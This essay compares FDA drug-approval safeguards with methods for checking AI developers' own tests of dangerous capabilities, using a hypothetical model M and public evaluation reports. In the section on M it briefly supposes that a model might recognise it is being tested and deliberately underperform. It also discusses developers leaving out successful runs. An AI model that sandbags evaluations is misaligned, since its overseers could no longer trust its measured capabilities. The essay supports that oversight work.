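# Which drug-approval safeguards work for checking AI developers' evidence on dangerous capabilities

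## How drug makers and AI developers test their own products

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether to approve a new drug based mostly on evidence from trials that the company selling it designed, paid for and ran. Companies that train advanced AI models likewise run most of the tests of whether those models could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Drug regulators have had decades to develop safeguards for relying on companies' evidence, while the people who check AI companies' reports have had a few years. Some of them have looked to drug regulation for methods or proposed that governments approve AI models the way they approve drugs.

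A drug's sponsor is the company that runs its trials and applies for its approval. Carpenter and Ezell point out in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) that the sponsor isn't always the company that discovered the drug. A developer is the company that trains an AI model and reports on its capabilities.

### The path of a new drug

A drug's sponsor first tests the compound for toxicity in several animal species, then files an Investigational New Drug application with the FDA. According to an FDA chart, the application covers the drug's composition and manufacture, the early results and a plan for testing in people. The agency's reviewers have 30 days to look at it, according to Biotility, a training programme at the University of Florida. An institutional review board, a local panel of scientists and non-scientists, must also approve the trial's protocol, which sets out who may take part, what doses they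 get, which tests they undergo and for how long.

Trials in people go through three phases, and the FDA gives typical sizes for each. Phase 1 enrolls 20 to 80 people, usually healthy volunteers, and shows the most frequent side effects and often how the body breaks the drug down. In Phase 2, a few dozen to about 300 patients provide the first evidence of whether the drug works, often by comparison with a placebo. The FDA and the sponsor then meet to try to agree on how to run the Phase 3 trials, which enroll several hundred to about 3,000 people and test the drug in different populations, at different doses and in combination with other drugs.

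If the results look good, the sponsor submits a New Drug Application with all the animal and human data and its analyses. The FDA has 60 days to decide whether the application is complete enough to review. It aims to act on at least 90 percent of standard applications within ten months, and on priority drugs within six.

The sponsor does nearly all the work of testing a drug. It writes the protocol, recruits the hospitals, collects and analyses the data, and writes the application. An archived FDA page, *New Drug Development and Review Process*, refers to clinical studies "conducted by the drug's sponsor". The sponsor also pays for the trials, and industry fees help pay for the FDA's review. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) counts those fees as a weakness because the agency has to account for its budget to the companies it reviews.

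Against this dependence the FDA has seven main safeguards:

- The sponsor must specify the exact product, including how it makes it, so that the drug on sale is the drug that patients took in the trials.
- Before a trial starts, the sponsor writes down what it will measure and how it will analyse the results.
- Agency and sponsor discuss whether the large trials are big enough, and well enough designed, to show the effect in question.
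- Inspectors visit hospitals and clinics that ran a trial and compare the reported data with patients' charts.
- The sponsor hands over data on individual patients, and the agency's own statisticians can redo the analysis.
- After approval, doctors and companies report harms, and the FDA can require further studies.
- Without the agency's approval the sponsor may not sell the drug.

These checks also benefit from the fact that a drug trial is hard to hide. The sponsor has to register the molecule with the regulator before anyone takes it. Carpenter and Ezell note that the regulator then sees the trials and their results at roughly the same time as the firm, though with less precision.

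### Tests for dangerous capabilities

A dangerous capability test measures whether a model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm. The large developers test for mostly the same capabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has chapters on biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack and AI self-improvement, meaning the automation of AI research. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers the same areas. Developers test for automated research because a sudden speed-up in fields such as weapons development or AI could upset the balance of power between states.

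Each of these areas has one or more thresholds, levels of capability at which the developer says stronger precautions are needed. Anthropic has two for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use weapons capable of catastrophe. It reaches the upper one if it can replace the few world-leading specialists whose scarcity now limits the development of new weapons. The AI research threshold is reached if either the model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress has sped up dramatically and automation is probably the cause. In cybersecurity, a model in the top tier can carry out whole operations by itself, including inventing new means of attack.

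Developers write these definitions and can change them. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has sections on updated thresholds for AI research and for novel weapons. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reported that the novel-weapons wording had changed from "significantly help" to "functionally substitute", which looks like a harder threshold for a model to reach.

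In one test, Anthropic and Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, gave Mythos 5.1 a set of RNA sequences, each with a score from an experiment they did not describe to it. The model had to predict the scores of further sequences and then design new ones that would score as high as possible. It had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and a limit of one million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), and it made eight attempts. Dyno graded the output with the same rubric it had used for 57 skilled human participants, who had two to three hours each. Anthropic had set two thresholds, the 75th percentile of the human scores and the best human score. On average the model beat the 75th percentile at both prediction and design, and one of its eight attempts beat the best human at prediction.

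Anthropic still placed Mythos 5.1 below its threshold for novel weapons. It treats the RNA test as an early indicator, necessary but insufficient, and it also gave weight to experts who had worked with the model. They found that it rarely had new ideas, made over-optimistic plans and sometimes misstated what the literature had established. A finding of "below threshold" is therefore a judgement based on many results, usually without a single number like the main result of a drug trial.

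The scores also depend on elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can through prompts, tools, extra training or more attempts. In a second version of the RNA test, Anthropic gave the models eight graded reports from an earlier model's attempts, 24 hours of tool use and twice the tokens, and Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure. A model trained to refuse harmful requests will do badly on a bioweapons test even if it is capable of the task, so Anthropic did much of this testing on a "helpful-only" version with the safety training removed, though even that version occasionally refused. Results also depend on who is using the model. Three chemistry experts tried to plan an attack with Mythos 5.1's help. Two found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it zero on a scale of 0 to 4.

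A test score therefore reflects both the model and the effort that went into the test. It shows that the model can do at least this well. Establishing an upper limit on the model's ability requires a further argument that nobody could have got more out of it.

Developers report the results to outsiders in two kinds of document. A system card comes out with each new model and covers its capabilities, its safeguards and the tests behind the decision to release it. A risk report comes out at intervals and gives the developer's case that the danger across all its models is acceptable. Anthropic publishes its risk reports with redactions. Developers write both kinds of document themselves, and Anthropic ran most of the tests described in its documents in-house. Outside evaluators also take part. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten business days before release.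 It also received the model's scores on 212 benchmarks and interviewed a member of Anthropic's staff.

METR also reviews the risk reports, on terms that vary. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, Anthropic supplied a good deal of other non-public data. METR agreed in that review that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

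### Who gains from a weak test

A sponsor has to show that its drug works before selling it. A poor trial tends to blur the difference between drug and placebo, for example because it has too few patients, many patients skip their pills, or nurses measure blood pressure carelessly. The sponsor therefore has its own reasons to run a trial sensitive enough to detect the drug's effect. Carpenter and Ezell add that the regulator probably sets a higher bar than the firm would set for itself, which gives firms a reason to test more than they otherwise would. In evidence of efficacy, the FDA mostly has to watch for flaws that make a drug look better than it is, such as picking the most flattering outcome after the results are in.

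Unlike a drug maker trying to show that a drug works, an AI developer would usually like to report that a dangerous capability is absent, because crossing a threshold means tighter safeguards, restricted access or delay. Nearly everything that commonly goes wrong in a capability test, such as a broken tool, a short time limit, a clumsy prompt or a refusal, lowers the score. These errors can therefore favor the developer even when nobody cheats. A team that ran out of time the week before release and a team that spent months trying to get the model to succeed can both write "below threshold", and a reader may be unable to tell the two cases apart.

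Anthropic's case in its February 2026 risk report rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff, because most of its automated tests of AI research ability had become too easy to be informative, as METR explained in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. One person had left a question blank, and Anthropic's summary wrongly counted the blank as a negative answer. That error favours a developer arguing that a capability is absent, whereas a drug sponsor that counted missing patients as treatment failures would weaken its own case. METR (2026) accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low, partly because of evidence that had come in since the report, but judged the evidence in the report inadequate to establish it.

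The incentive to run weak tests has limits. Developers sell capability, and the same system cards report many benchmarks on which they want the highest possible score. They also sometimes report bad news. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) describes how OpenAI gave that model its top rating after expert-led testing in which the model found unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system and built working attacks on them. Anthropic treats its recent models as having reached the lower biological threshold without claiming to have proved it, and once the matching precautions are in place, it may spend less time on whether a model has crossed that threshold. If that pattern is general, the incentive to run a weak test should be strongest at the next threshold up, where the developer has not yet prepared the precautions and a positive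 result would be expensive.

The closer parallel in medicine is evidence on safety. A sponsor would like to report that its drug does not damage the liver, and a small, short, careless trial makes that easier. Even a good Phase 3 trial of 3,000 people will most likely include no case of a harm that affects one patient in 10,000. But the sponsor has to enrol thousands of patients to prove efficacy, and doctors record side effects in those same patients. An AI developer has no comparable need to enrol more testers in a bioweapons test or to give them more time.

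Drug regulators also know roughly which harms to test for. Carpenter and Ezell think the list of things that could go wrong with a drug is usually manageable, and they give liver damage as an example of a harm with an established set of measurements. AI Now doubts that anyone could draw up such a list in advance for a general-purpose model. Developers partly avoid this problem by testing for a few named dangers, but they miss any others.

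Whether a drug safeguard can help with AI evidence depends on what fault it catches, what it needs in order to work, and whether those conditions exist in AI. The two fields differ most on the first point, because a check designed to catch a sponsor exaggerating may miss a developer whose test was too weak. The FDA's 60-day check that an application is complete, for example, catches missing studies, which can also be a fault in AI reports. The check requires a settled list of required studies and someone with the authority to send the application back. Anthropic did not run its older automated tests of AI research ability on Mythos 5.1 because recent models had already exceeded the best human scores on them. That was a sensible reason, but Anthropic made the choice itself, and a completeness check can do little until someone other than the developer decides which tests are required.

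### Model M

Suppose a developer is about to release a model, M, and reports that M is below the developer's threshold for autonomous cyberattack. Its testers gave M 30 tasks, with 10 attempts at each, and M failed every time.

M is invented, and its result is more clear-cut than real ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a model from September, reports that Opus 5.5 equalled or beat its predecessors on every cyber test in the card, but that the company saw no sign the model could develop new means of attack. A reader of that card has to weigh the model's considerable ability against a judgement about what it still lacks, whereas a reader of M's result only has to decide whether to believe the zero.

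M's 300 failures may mean that it cannot do the tasks, but they could also have other causes. M might have refused, or run out of its token allowance halfway through a promising attack. A tool in the test environment might have been broken, or some of the tasks might have had no solution. The testers might have used an earlier version of M than the one customers will get. M might have recognised that it was being tested and deliberately underperformed. The developer might have run 40 tasks and reported only 30. Even if none of this happened, 300 failures would show only that the true success rate is probably low, not that it is zero. The developer's report would contain the same sentence in every one of these cases, so someone who had only the report could not tell them apart.

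## Establishing what was tested and when a change calls for a new test

M may have failed 300 times because the testers had an earlier version than the one customers will get. A report that gives only the model's name doesn't rule this out. Someone checking the report needs to know exactly what the developer tested and whether the result still holds after later changes. AI developers could identify what they tested more exactly than drug makers can, but it is much harder to decide whether an old result still holds after a change to a model than after a change to a tablet.

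### What identifies a drug

A New Drug Application describes the active ingredient and its structure, every inactive ingredient, the dosage form, the factories, the manufacturing steps, and the strength and purity limits each batch must meet. It generally includes samples of the drug as well, according to *Content and format of an NDA*, CustomsMobile's copy of the federal rule. The manufacturer keeps a record of the materials, equipment and steps used for each batch. If someone doubts a trial's result, an inspector can trace the patients' tablets to a particular batch and check whether the company still makes them the same way.

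Carpenter and Ezell treat an identifiable product as one of the conditions that make approval regulation possible. An identifiable product also lets regulators pool evidence, since the experiences of a thousand patients can be combined only if they all took the same drug.

### Which changes need permission

Companies keep changing their drugs after approval. They find a new supplier, buy a bigger mixing tank or switch to a plastic bottle. The federal rule on such changes, eCFR's *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA*, sorts them by how likely they are to damage the drug's identity, strength, quality, purity or potency:

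- If the potential for damage is substantial, the company needs the FDA's approval before it sells the changed drug. Examples are a new formulation, or a new method of synthesis that may leave different impurities.
- If it is moderate, the company notifies the FDA and waits 30 days. In that time the agency can reply that the change needs approval after all, or that information is missing.
- If it is minimal, the company describes the change in its next annual report. Replacing a machine with another of the same design usually falls here, as does removing a colouring.

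A company must always assess the effects of a manufacturing change before selling drugs made with it. A company that adds a quality check or strengthens a warning can often go ahead as soon as the FDA receives the notice, but one that loosens a specification usually has to wait. When a company makes several related changes together, FDA's *Changes to an Approved NDA or ANDA* recommends following the strictest category that applies to any of them.

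The company classifies each change first, and the FDA may not hear of a minor one until months after it happened. As a safeguard, the agency can inspect the records. The parallel rule for biological products in the eCFR also lets the agency order a company to stop distribution if the agency later rejects a change already made.

Experience has let the FDA relax some of these categories. Outsourcing-Pharma's *US FDA calls for annual reports of postapproval manufacturing changes* (2014) describes a list of changes that companies used to file as separate supplements and that the agency had come to regard as low-risk. Companies should still keep the batch records and test data for these changes. Nobody has a comparable history of changes to AI models on which to base such a list.

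### When a changed drug counts as the same

A company that reformulates a tablet doesn't normally have to repeat its Phase 3 trials. It can instead show that the new version is bioequivalent to the old one, meaning that it delivers about the same amount of the drug into the blood at about the same rate. Typically, a few dozen healthy volunteers take one version and, after a gap, the other, and researchers compare the drug's peak concentration in the blood and the total exposure over time.

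For each measure, analysts calculate the ratio of the new version's average (a geometric mean) to the old version's, with a 90 percent confidence interval, a range of ratios that fit the data reasonably well. The whole interval must lie between 80 and 125 percent. Because 1.25 is 1 divided by 0.8, the result is the same whichever version is the numerator.

The rule is stricter than permission to sell a tablet that is 20 percent weaker, though people sometimes read it that way. Suppose a new tablet delivers 92 percent of the old exposure. A good study might produce an interval of 86 to 98 percent, which passes. A smaller or sloppier study of the same tablet might produce 78 to 108 percent, which fails because the interval extends below 80 percent. The company therefore bears the consequences of a weak study. An AI developer could face the same burden of proof if it had to show that a changed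 model's success rate lay within a stated margin of the old model's. If it ran too few attempts, the interval would be too wide to pass.

Bioequivalence works because pharmacologists have good reason to think that the same molecule, at the same concentration in the blood, will have the same effects. That reasoning is weaker for biological drugs such as antibodies, which living cells produce. A new cell line may attach different sugars to the protein or leave different impurities. Laboratory tests can't always show which differences matter, so the manufacturing process partly defines the product.

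The makers of these drugs use comparability testing, which compares batches from before and after the change for structure, purity and biological activity. If doubt remains, they go on to studies in animals or people. The two versions must be highly similar, and any differences must not harm safety or efficacy. In 1998 the maker of Eprex, an anaemia drug, replaced a stabilising ingredient in the version it sold outside the United States. Over the next few years some patients developed antibodies that shut down their production of red blood cells, and investigators still disagree about exactly how the new formulation contributed.

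An AI model resembles a biological drug in that training twice with the same recipe produces two different models. But a trained model can be copied perfectly, so there is no batch-to-batch variation. AI also has no equivalent of blood concentration, an easily measured quantity that is a reliable substitute for measuring the effect people care about.

### What would identify a model

To say what it tested, a developer would have to record at least six things:

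- The weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model responds. A cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file, changes if even one of those numbers does.
- The system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a user's request.
- The tools, such as a web browser, a code interpreter or a network scanner.
- The surrounding software, which may run the model in a loop, store its notes or divide work among several copies.
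- The reasoning budget, meaning how many tokens, how much time and how many attempts the model got.
- The safeguards, including training to refuse, filters on requests and answers, and checks on who may use the model, with a note of which ones the testers switched off.

A hash identifies a model's weights more exactly than any chemical test identifies a tablet, but an outsider needs some access to the developer's systems to confirm that the model on sale has the same hash. The other five items are easy to record for a single test but hard to keep fixed afterwards, because customers supply their own prompts, tools and software, whereas patients seldom change a tablet's formulation.

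Carpenter and Ezell think any licensing scheme will have difficulty determining when a modified model counts as "new" and needs its own approval, because companies all along the distribution chain can fine-tune a model (train it further on a smaller set of examples) or build software around it. A regulator could know everything about the original model without ever seeing the modified version. For dangerous capabilities, it is sensible to test the most capable configuration that customers could plausibly put together and to record what that configuration was.

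### How much changes after training can add

*AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) reviews published results on tools, prompting methods, surrounding software, ways of choosing among several answers, and fine-tuning on generated data. It estimates how much extra training compute would have brought the same improvement. The estimate was more than five times the original amount for most methods and more than twenty times for some. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training. The models are now old and the paper includes no new experiments, so the exact multiples are weak evidence about current systems.

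More recent work has concentrated on the reasoning budget. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with budgets of between 5 million and 100 million tokens per attempt. On several benchmarks, including mathematics and cybersecurity, scores kept rising well past the budgets that published evaluations normally use, but on a medical benchmark they soon levelled off.

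The AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability*, an article on the same research, expresses the effect on hacking as a time horizon. This is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes 80 percent of the time. For the most advanced models, the horizon rose from about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million, with no change to the weights. One simulated attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model could finish it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

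The models in these hacking tests were told whether each answer was correct, which makes it more useful to keep trying. Real attackers often get the same feedback because they can see whether a break-in worked, but someone planning a chemical synthesis may not. The results are therefore more reliable evidence about cyberattacks than about weapons development.

Newer models also gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so a budget that was adequate for one model may be too small for its successor. But newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 percent of tasks, depending on the task set. Brown argues in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute* that developers' safety frameworks should plan for realistic use with large budgets, which would at least keep the verdict from depending on a small test budget.

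### How little one version's result says about the next

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) makes it hard to treat one model's clear failure as reassurance about the next. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong defences and, unlike the institute's earlier ones, no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every attempt to break into it. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. A July report that Sol could not break into such a network would have been accurate but would have given no useful warning about models that OpenAI released within the next few months.

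Sol is OpenAI's cheaper line, so the comparison is not quite between successive versions of a single product. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also notes that the older model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. Sol had considerable ability despite scoring zero. Irregular, a security company, compared Sol with GPT-6 Astra in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Sol solved 17 percent of the hard challenges on one set of real systems, and the newer model solved 39 percent. On a separate set of full attack scenarios, the average success rate rose from 27 to 59 percent. Those improvements are large, but they don't look like a jump from no success to complete success. Graded results of this kind give a report's reader some chance of anticipating what the next model will be able to do.

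The success rate could not improve between the two Astra versions because it was already perfect. But *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the median successful run fell from 42.6 hours to 15.4, and its cost from $429 to $168. A pass-or-fail test would not have shown this change, which matters to an attacker with little money.

The same name can also cover more than one model. Anthropic gave the AI Security Institute two checkpoints (saved states of the model's weights) of Claude Mythos Preview. The institute reported that the earlier one completed a 32-step simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts. According to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, the newer one completed it in 6 of 10 and also solved a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had solved. With only ten attempts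 each, the rise from 3 to 6 could be luck, so the second simulation is better evidence that the checkpoints differed in capability.

Even a correct version number would not be enough to apply the Zero Energy result to the public GPT-6.2 Astra. The institute tested a pre-release version with its cyber safeguards off, and a setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than intended. According to Thesis9, OpenAI then released the model with tighter safeguards and extra vetting for people who wanted broader access. The result shows what the model could do under the test conditions, and a reader needs all of these details to judge what a member of the public could get it to do.

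### Approving changes in advance

Medical devices are the closest existing hybrid of drugs and AI models, because many contain AI software that the maker wants to keep improving. Since 2022, US law has allowed a device maker to submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. Under FDA guidance, the plan describes the specific changes the maker intends to make. For each change, it sets out a protocol covering the data, the retraining, the tests and the results that the new version must achieve. It also assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including their combined effect.

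Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can release a listed change without another application if the new version passes the agreed tests. The changes must keep the device within its intended use. A company whose software detects strokes on brain scans could plan to retrain it for another brand of scanner, but not to diagnose tumours. The drug rule similarly lets a company agree in advance on the tests for a type of manufacturing change, and the FDA may then move that change into a lighter category.

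Such a plan needs a narrow intended use, which a general-purpose model doesn't have, and the model's developer can't list every change that customers might make. I still expect a plan to work if it covers only one capability and one kind of change.

M's developer might agree that it can raise the token allowance to 50 million per attempt if M still fails all 30 tasks at that allowance, and that a single success would require a full assessment. Unlike a device maker, M's developer would benefit from a broken test, so someone outside the company would need to approve the plan.

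A change plan also carries forward any weakness in the original evidence. Lunde (2026) looked for trials of the 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had cleared by December 5, 2025. Only 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, 12 had posted results, and 3 had evaluations of outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. Lunde searched a trial registry and a database of publications, so the count could miss studies that companies kept private. Many devices reach the market because their makers show that they are similar to an earlier device, which doesn't require a trial of patient outcomes. Even so, for nearly all of the 1,357 devices, an update can match the old version's accuracy without anyone outside the company knowing whether either version helps patients. An updated M that matches the old M on 30 tasks has the same problem if the tasks were poor stand-ins for real attacks.

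Generative AI makes the device rules harder to apply. PYMNTS's *FDA Weighs Clinician-Style Tests for Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026) describes a discussion paper on devices that use it, which the FDA published in August 2026. Such a device can answer similar questions differently, and its behaviour can change when the underlying model, safeguards or data sources do. Since nobody can test every possible conversation, the agency is considering whether makers should demonstrate a device's competence at a clinical task, somewhat as doctors demonstrate theirs. Makers would first run benchmarks and then confirm the results with real patients and clinicians, though not always in a prospective trial. The test would apply to the completed device, which is the right unit for M as well. But a device's maker can work out what to test from its clinical task, and a general-purpose model has no such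 task.

### When current AI rules call for fresh testing

The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to meet their obligations under the AI Act. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers who sign the Code run lighter evaluations at "trigger points", which they can define by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, reasoning budget or the tools a model can use. They carry out a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market, and again if something, such as further training, additional tools or a larger reasoning budget, has materially undermined their reasons for considering the risk acceptable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, likewise says the full process is due before a significant update.

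These triggers cover most of what identifies a model. But each developer chooses and justifies its own trigger points, and the lighter evaluations don't have to meet the Code's standards for rigorous testing. A developer could miss a large gain because its lighter evaluation was too weak to prompt a thorough one.

The Code also has a rough counterpart to bioequivalence. According to the encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a developer can avoid independent external evaluation by showing that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. The comparison relies partly on benchmark scores. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* on artificialintelligenceact.eu adds that developers need not publish summaries for similarly safe or safer models. Benchmark scores are much weaker evidence than blood concentrations, because two models with similar scores on ordinary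 tests may differ on the dangerous task, or at a budget that neither test allowed.

Company frameworks have used similar triggers. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers new frontier models, as well as significant changes in how the company deploys an existing model if those changes make earlier reports inapplicable. It excludes incremental updates with unchanged or more limited capabilities, which assumes that someone has already established that the capabilities haven't increased. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in the versions of late 2024 and 2025, required a full assessment when a model was notably more capable than the last one assessed, or when six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated. The six-month rule acted like an expiry date for assessments, since people get better at using a model even when its developer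 changes nothing.

### Five changes to model M

The developer of M now wants to make five changes. The table gives one reasonable way to sort them, with the nearest drug category for comparison.

| Change to M | Test it should trigger | Nearest drug category |
|---|---|---|
| New system prompt | A sample of the 30 tasks, or all of them if the prompt adds planning methods or hacking advice | Annual report, or 30-day notice |
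| New tool | All 30 tasks with the tool, plus new tasks if it opens another route of attack | Notice for a calculator, prior approval for a tool that reaches networks |
| Fine-tuning | All 30 tasks, plus new tests of refusals and of other dangerous capabilities | Prior approval |
| Longer reasoning | All 30 tasks at the new maximum budget | Prior approval |
| Safeguard removed | No new capability test if the testers had already switched it off, otherwise all 30 tasks | Prior approval |

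How much retesting a change needs depends largely on whether the original tests already covered it. If M's testers tried elaborate hacking prompts, their tests already cover a new prompt that makes M more polite. If they gave M 50 million tokens per attempt, rerunning the tests would reveal nothing new when the developer raises customers' allowance from 2 million to 10 million. The table's entry for longer reasoning applies when the new budget exceeds the tested one. A developer that tests broadly at the start therefore has less retesting to do later.

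Fine-tuning is different because it changes the weights, so no earlier test can have covered the resulting model. It can also restore abilities that the developer tried to keep out. The AI Security Institute reported in October 2026 that removing dangerous data before training was an effective safeguard for openly released protein models, but that it might not survive fine-tuning. Before letting customers fine-tune M, the developer should fine-tune a copy on hacking material and test that copy.

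Removing a safeguard doesn't change the weights or their capabilities, but it may change what the public can do with them. If the testers had switched the safeguard off, the 300 failures they recorded remain valid, and the developer only has to reconsider the parts of its case for release that relied on the safeguard. If the safeguard was on, some of the failures may have been refusals, so the old result can't support the new release.

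In practice the changes will probably arrive together, and a new tool may be useless to M until it also has a longer budget. The developer should test the changes together, as customers will receive them. It should also compare the result with the last version that went through full testing, because small permitted changes compound. Ten updates that each raise a success rate by 25 percent would multiply it by more than nine.

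The developer can't copy the bioequivalence rule directly, because the rule relies on a ratio and M's starting success rate was zero. The developer needs an absolute trigger instead. After 300 failures, even one success under the same conditions would be reason enough for a full assessment.

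## Fixing the test plan before the results are known

A developer could run 40 tasks and report only the 30 that M failed, and a complete record of M's weights, tools and token budget would not reveal this. Drug regulators face the same problem with sponsors who measure many things and report the best. They ask the sponsor to fix the endpoint, the analysis and the decision rule before anyone sees the results. This is called prespecification, and it transfers well to experiments in which people attempt a task with and without a model, but badly to elicitation, because a tester who finds a better method halfway through ought to use it.

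### How a sponsor commits itself

A company testing a blood pressure drug could measure pressure after four, eight or twelve weeks, with patients sitting or standing, and count strokes, heart attacks and deaths. Suppose the drug does nothing and the company makes 20 independent comparisons, each with a 5 percent chance of a false positive. The chance that at least one looks like a success is 64 percent. So the company names a primary endpoint in advance, the one outcome that will determine whether the trial succeeds.

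Next the sponsor defines what it wants to estimate. Some patients will stop taking their tablets, and others will start a second drug. The sponsor could compare everyone as originally assigned, whatever they went on to take, or it could try to estimate what would have happened if everyone had kept to the treatment. A drug with unpleasant side effects can look much better on the second measure. International guidance from 2019, ICH E9(R1), calls the chosen quantity the estimand. To define it, a sponsor specifies the treatments, the patients, the outcome, how events such as dropping out will be handled, and the summary figure, for example a difference in average blood pressure.

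The sponsor's statisticians then write a statistical analysis plan. It covers the test they will use, how they will handle missing data, the subgroups they will examine and any early looks at the results. They finish it before unblinding, when they learn which patients got the drug.

When the sponsor discusses the large trials with the FDA, it can ask for a special protocol assessment, in which the agency agrees in writing that a trial of this design could support approval. The agency can later withdraw its agreement only in limited circumstances, such as when a serious scientific problem emerges. Finally, the sponsor enters the trial in a public registry. US law requires this for most drug trials beyond Phase 1, within 21 days of the first patient's enrolment. ClinicalTrials.gov, the American registry, opened in 2000 and now has over half a million entries (Vaccaro, *Preregistration for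 Experiments with AI Agents*, 2026).

### What happened to drug results under registration

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later. Investigators had registered all of the later trials before publication but none of the earlier ones.

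Kaplan and Irvin checked some other explanations. The later trials were no more likely to compare the drug with an effective rival, since about 60 percent of both groups used a placebo. Companies had not withdrawn either; they contributed money or drugs to 23 of the 25 later trials. Most tellingly, 12 of the 25 found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular outcome other than the primary one. If those investigators had been free to choose their main outcome at the end, the success rate might have been about the same as before 2000.

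The comparison still can't separate the effect of registration from that of other changes around 2000. Promising new heart drugs may have become scarcer, and better routine care may have left less room for improvement. On Kaplan and Irvin's own list, 18 of the 25 later trials were first funded before the registry existed, so registration can hardly have shaped their original design, though it could still have stopped investigators from switching outcomes at the end. Low success rates may also be normal for very large trials. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, a later review, found that only 33 of 120 such trials favoured the treatment on the primary outcome.

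Research on antidepressants gives stronger evidence because it compares two accounts of the same trials. Erick Turner and colleagues (2008) took 74 trials of 12 drugs, with 12,564 patients, from the FDA's files and looked for each one in the journals. *Effectiveness of antidepressants* explains that companies had registered these trials with the agency, so the files included the ones they never published. *Reporting bias in medical research* reports that the FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and that journals published 37 of those. Of the 36 trials the FDA considered negative or questionable, 22 were never published, 11 were published with a positive conclusion, and only 3 were published with a conclusion that matched the FDA's. As a result, 94 percent of the published trials appeared positive, while the FDA considered 51 percent of all 74 positive. The drugs' average effect also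 looked about a third larger in the journals than in the FDA's data.

A follow-up with 31 more trials, *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases*, found ten negative trials that had become positive in the journals because their authors left out unfavourable outcomes or swapped the primary outcome with a secondary one. Nobody outside the companies could have known this without the FDA's reviews. The public record of those reviews is also incomplete. For *Initial Severity and Antidepressant Benefits*, researchers requested the FDA's files on six antidepressants, and the released documents lacked the average improvement for nine failed trials.

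An AI developer reporting that a capability is absent would have the opposite temptation, to make the model's results look worse. It could leave out the runs in which the model succeeded, which would be the equivalent of the 22 missing drug trials. It could also drop tasks after seeing the scores, count refusals as failures, or report the average over several prompts when one prompt worked far better than the rest. A test plan fixed in advance can rule out all of these choices, just as it rules out switching outcomes in a drug trial.

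Few outsiders could currently tell that a developer had made such a choice. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 100,000 published AI benchmark results and found that 96.5 percent lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt or the token limit. Where a developer and an outside tester both reported on the same thing, the outsiders supplied 16.6 percent of these settings and the developers supplied none.

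### A laboratory trial with novices

An uplift trial compares how well people do a task with and without an AI model. It has participants, a control group and an endpoint, so researchers can borrow almost all of its design from drug trials. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory uplift trial so far. The team, mostly from the research organisation Active Site, borrowed from drug trials in this way.

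The researchers recruited 153 people with at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory methods, mostly undergraduates. A statistician outside the team randomly assigned 76 to work with the internet alone and 77 to have AI models as well. Everyone had four hours of training in using such models before learning which group they were in. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants attended up to 39 four-hour laboratory sessions, with no instruction except on safety. Their five tasks together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence, but used harmless materials. Staff who didn't know which participants had used AI judged the samples.

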